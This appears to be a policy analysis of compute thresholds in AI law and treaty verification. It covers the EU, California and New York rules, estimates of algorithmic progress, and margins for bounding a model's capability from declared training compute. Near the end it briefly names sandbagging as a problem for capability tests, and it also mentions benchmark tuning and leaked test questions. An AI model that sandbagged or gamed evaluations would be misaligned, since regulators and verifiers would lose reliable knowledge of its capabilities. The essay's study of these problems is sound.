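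The EU presumes that a model above the compute threshold is at least as capable as the most advanced models. A developer can contest this with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also give a model that falls below the threshold the same classification (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

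The Commission must also amend the threshold when technical progress requires it. MLex reported in August 2025 that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) called the threshold outdated and reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The consolidated text of 27 July still sets it at 10²⁵.

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Each year, starting by January 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The legislature also acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need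 further legislation.

New York's original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model, even if their own training used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This clause addressed one of the largest gaps in a compute count. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed it. The governor signed the amendments in March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). At the federal level, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act.

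### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. A regulator can calculate it easily, estimate it before training starts and check it with the company that supplied the computing power, without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so small developers stay below the threshold. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the rules generally gets a weaker model. Capability tests are more informative, but they can only be run once a model exists.

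Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they don't want it to determine which safety measures a developer must take. In their scheme, crossing the compute threshold leads to notification and testing, and the test results help decide what happens next.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. The two accept that some of these challenges are relevant, but reply that her paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and doesn't accurately represent existing rules.

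Later evidence supports Hooker's doubts about training compute as a proxy. Kimi K2 far outscored DBRX with almost the same training compute, and GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, probably with less. When a regulator uses a compute threshold to decide which models to test, such errors are tolerable above the threshold because testing can correct them. Models below it usually go untested, so the regulator is in effect treating the threshold as an upper limit on how dangerous those models can be.

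Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, although post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Some developers now use much more compute for post-training, which strengthens the case for counting it, as California does. But counting post-training compute doesn't help much when a small amount of it produces a large gain.

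### Progress at the frontier and catch-up

Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed for a given capability, through better methods or better data. If a new method needs only a quarter of the compute, its efficiency gain is 4. Researchers then define

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

so 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method is worth 4 × 10²⁴ with the old one.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) separates two rates. Frontier progress is how much the strongest models improve through better methods, for a given growth in compute. It is hard to measure because nobody knows how well older methods would have worked with today's compute. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached. Researchers can estimate it from release dates, scores and compute figures. Catch-up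 may be faster because later developers can train on the first model's outputs and know that the level is achievable.

If an agreement prohibits a capability level that some model has already reached, the catch-up rate determines how quickly a compute limit loosens. For a level no model has reached, the verifier has to rely on estimates of frontier progress.

### Estimates of about 3 times a year

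The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, separate from their work on the ECI. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission, reproduces their data, which relate the loss of 231 language models to their compute and publication date. The estimate leaves out post-training, so it probably understates the total improvement.

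*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also estimates a factor of about 3 a year, using the prices of running benchmarks. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To get from there to 3, the paper looks only at open models, which reduces the effect of competition on prices, and divides by the fall in hardware prices.

The two results agree less than they seem to, because one is about the compute needed to train a model and the other is about the cost of running it. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it for longer, which may not save any training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the rate of algorithmic progress is about 4 times a year.

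### MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times

MIRI's analysis combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis' index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, the author listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. GPT-4 was the first model to reach level 20, in March 2023, and the compute needed to reach that level fell by a factor of 8.6 a year until July 2025. At level 25, it fell by a factor of 210 a year. The median yearly factor across levels was 16, and the average weighted by the author's confidence in each level was 57, which the author rounds to 60.

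Level 45, where the fitted line falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year, has a large effect on that average. Removing this level and keeping the other weights would reduce the average from 57 to about 25.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists xAI's Grok 3 as the first model at capability level 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, by estimate. Research can't have advanced that far in a week, so the difference was between developers. A critic argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used a lot of compute for their capability. The author reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16× per year and an average of 44× per year, and the critic withdrew the claim.

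Other objections are harder to answer:

- The method picks the model with the least compute at each level, so it also picks models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated.
- Developers may have tuned newer models for the benchmarks, or trained them on leaked questions.
- The scores of reasoning models come from their highest effort setting, so users pay for part of the saving in training compute each time they run the model.

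Allowing for other evidence, the author expects catch-up of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and the author predicted that some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP a year later. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, a fall of 13 times, so the two disagreed less than a reader of their argument might expect. Gemini 4 Argon scored only 53, so Artificial Analysis has evidently rescaled the index since then, and checking the prediction would require scores on the old version.

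Ho and colleagues had tried almost the same method in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and they considered the method quite unreliable. Their preferred method assumes a fixed relationship between compute and capability, but MIRI's author objects that they estimated that relationship from only 12 Llama models.

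### Why the rate is so uncertain

A survey by Epoch AI found that error bars across the published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Statistical estimates often wrongly assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that this assumption could make growth look up to nine times faster than it is.

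The rate at which the limit loosens also depends on the skill. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a rate of about 2.5 to 3.5 times a year for predicting text and for the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks, but more than 10 times a year for mathematics and coding. A verifier concerned with hacking should probably use the higher figure.

Efficiency gains may also depend on the scale of training. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If efficiency gains keep growing with scale, a low cap on training compute would keep developers from getting the full benefit of some new methods. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below any cap that states are likely to agree on.

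### What a fixed cap allows after two years

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C allows what originally took

C × g^t

The table applies this to MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Improvement per year | Source of the rate | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Bottom of both 80% ranges | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024); Gundlach and colleagues | 9 × 10²⁴ |
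| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁶ |
| 20 times | MIRI author's expectation | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 times | MIRI's weighted average, rounded | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

If training efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, a developer could match Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, within the cap after about 3.3 years. At a factor of 20 a year, this would take less than 15 months.

These figures assume a constant rate, although the MIRI author's estimate of 20 covers only one year ahead. The larger figures may also go beyond any level reached when the agreement began, and catch-up rates don't apply past that point. The agreement could also slow progress. The data come from years when developers could learn from ever stronger models and had more compute for experiments each year. A cap that every major developer obeyed would remove some of these advantages, though existing models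 could still be used to train new ones.

### Assembling an upper limit

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years after an agreement begins, and the record is genuine. To set an upper limit on the resulting model's capabilities, the verifier estimates how much compute a developer would have needed at the start of the agreement to match the best model this run could produce. The verifier multiplies the declared figure by a margin for each way of getting more capability from the same compute, then looks at what models trained with that much compute could do.

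Counting the compute is the easiest step. Erben and colleagues report that estimates from hardware and from model size differ by at most a factor of 2. A factor of 4 is a reasonable allowance for differences in the training recipe, because a model with a better split between size and data could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of the compute. The main concern with data is distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, a reduction by a factor of about 30.

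Heim and Koessler's upper estimate of the gain from post-training is a factor of 20, enough to include the tenfold saving that Epoch AI estimates for reasoning methods. Ruiloba Portilla's results on GPQA Diamond suggest that longer reasoning at test time can make up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute.

These margins apply if the verifier compares the run with models that have only been pre-trained. The verifier could instead compare it with finished models, tested at their highest effort when the agreement began. MIRI's rate of 20 times a year already includes better data, post-training and longer reasoning, so separate margins for them would count them twice. The verifier would still need a margin for a developer who was ahead of the others from the start. The gap between Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests a factor of about 10.

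| Step | Compared with pre-trained models | Compared with finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Declared compute | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Counting | × 2 | × 2 |
| Recipe | × 4 | × 10 for a developer already ahead |
| Data and distillation | × 30 | Included |
| Post-training | × 20 | Included |
| Test-time compute | × 10 | Included |
| Two years of progress | × 9 (3 times a year) | × 400 (20 times a year) |
| Upper limit | 4 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10²⁷ |

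In the comparison with finished models, elapsed time accounts for about two-thirds of the total margin on a logarithmic scale. In the other comparison, distillation contributes most at first, and elapsed time overtakes it after about three years. The margin for counting operations is the smallest in both, so re-running training steps to confirm the count would tighten the limit very little. Re-runs are more useful for confirming the declared data and post-training.

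Both totals are rough. They may be too high, because much of the benefit of reasoning training comes from longer reasoning, so the margins overlap, and few developers would achieve the full gain from every factor at once. But none of the factors is a proven maximum. They come from different tasks and models, and a new method could exceed any of them.

### The cost of setting the limit too high or too low

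Suppose an agreement prohibits a level of capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach when the agreement began. With an 8,000-fold margin, the verifier could approve a run two years later only if it used less than about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A single H100 chip running at the speed Meta achieved for Llama 3 could perform that much computation in about a year. With the margins from the other comparison, the cap would be low enough for the same chip to reach it in a week. Either cap would prohibit GPT-3, a model from 2020, along with a very large number of harmless models.

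If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model can go untested. How low it should be depends on what happens to models above it. If missing a dangerous model would do 1,000 times as much harm as testing a safe one, a regulator should test any model with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Prohibiting a safe model does more harm than testing it, so the threshold for prohibition should be higher than the threshold for testing. Yet MIRI's proposed prohibition starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for closer scrutiny, which suggests that MIRI is much more pessimistic about the risks.

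A low threshold for tests also uses up the regulator's time. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each evaluation took three people two months, the unit could complete 72 a year. Erben and colleagues' projections for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, with their uncertainty included.

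Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, partly because they want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and the compute used for notable models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. A threshold that followed this growth would rise from 10²⁵ to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. A threshold meant to hold capability constant would have to fall over the same period, to about 10²⁴ FLOP if the compute needed for a given capability shrinks 3-fold a year, or to 2.5 × 10²² if it shrinks 20-fold. A treaty that limits capability therefore can't update its threshold the way a regulator tracking the most advanced models would.

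### Keeping the limit up to date

The simplest remedy is a threshold that falls on a fixed schedule:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Developers would know the rules in advance, but the negotiators would have to choose g. If they chose 3 and the true rate was 20, the cap would be 44 times too high after two years, and if the numbers were reversed, it would be 44 times too low. A falling threshold would also cover older models that were legal when trained, unless it applied only to new runs. Legislators may not let the threshold fall at all. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, asks the bill's sponsors to let the threshold fall, because that version only let it rise.

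Regular refitting would replace the assumed rate with a measured one. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, and California requires one every year. If a limit loosens by a factor of 20 a year, it loosens by a factor of about 4.5 in six months, so reviews twice a year allow a much smaller margin than annual ones. But reviews can only use models that the verifier knows about, and an agreement that stopped most large runs would leave fewer of them. It would help if regulators funded their own experiments on algorithmic efficiency, as Erben and colleagues propose. The EU's experience also shows that a duty to update a threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone will update it.

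Direct tests could then be limited to models near the compute threshold. Suppose a review finds that reaching the prohibited capability level now takes 10²⁵ FLOP. If the verifier allows a factor of 2 for errors in counting compute, 10 for a developer who is ahead and 4.5 for six months of progress, it could approve runs below about 10²³ FLOP from compute alone, prohibit those above 10²⁵ and test the ones in between. Kimi K2 and GPT-3 would both need tests, so the verifier would still face the problems of elicitation, sandbagging and model access that it had hoped to avoid.

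A full training record could shrink this middle range. The margins for a developer's lead and for recent progress allow for methods that the verifier hasn't measured. If the record proves that a run used only a familiar recipe, familiar data and no undeclared teacher, the verifier can drop most of both margins and use a scaling law for that recipe. The verifier could then reserve tests for runs that use an unfamiliar method or have checkpoints that perform unusually well for their compute. Erben and colleagues suggest using outliers in a similar way to decide which developers to investigate.
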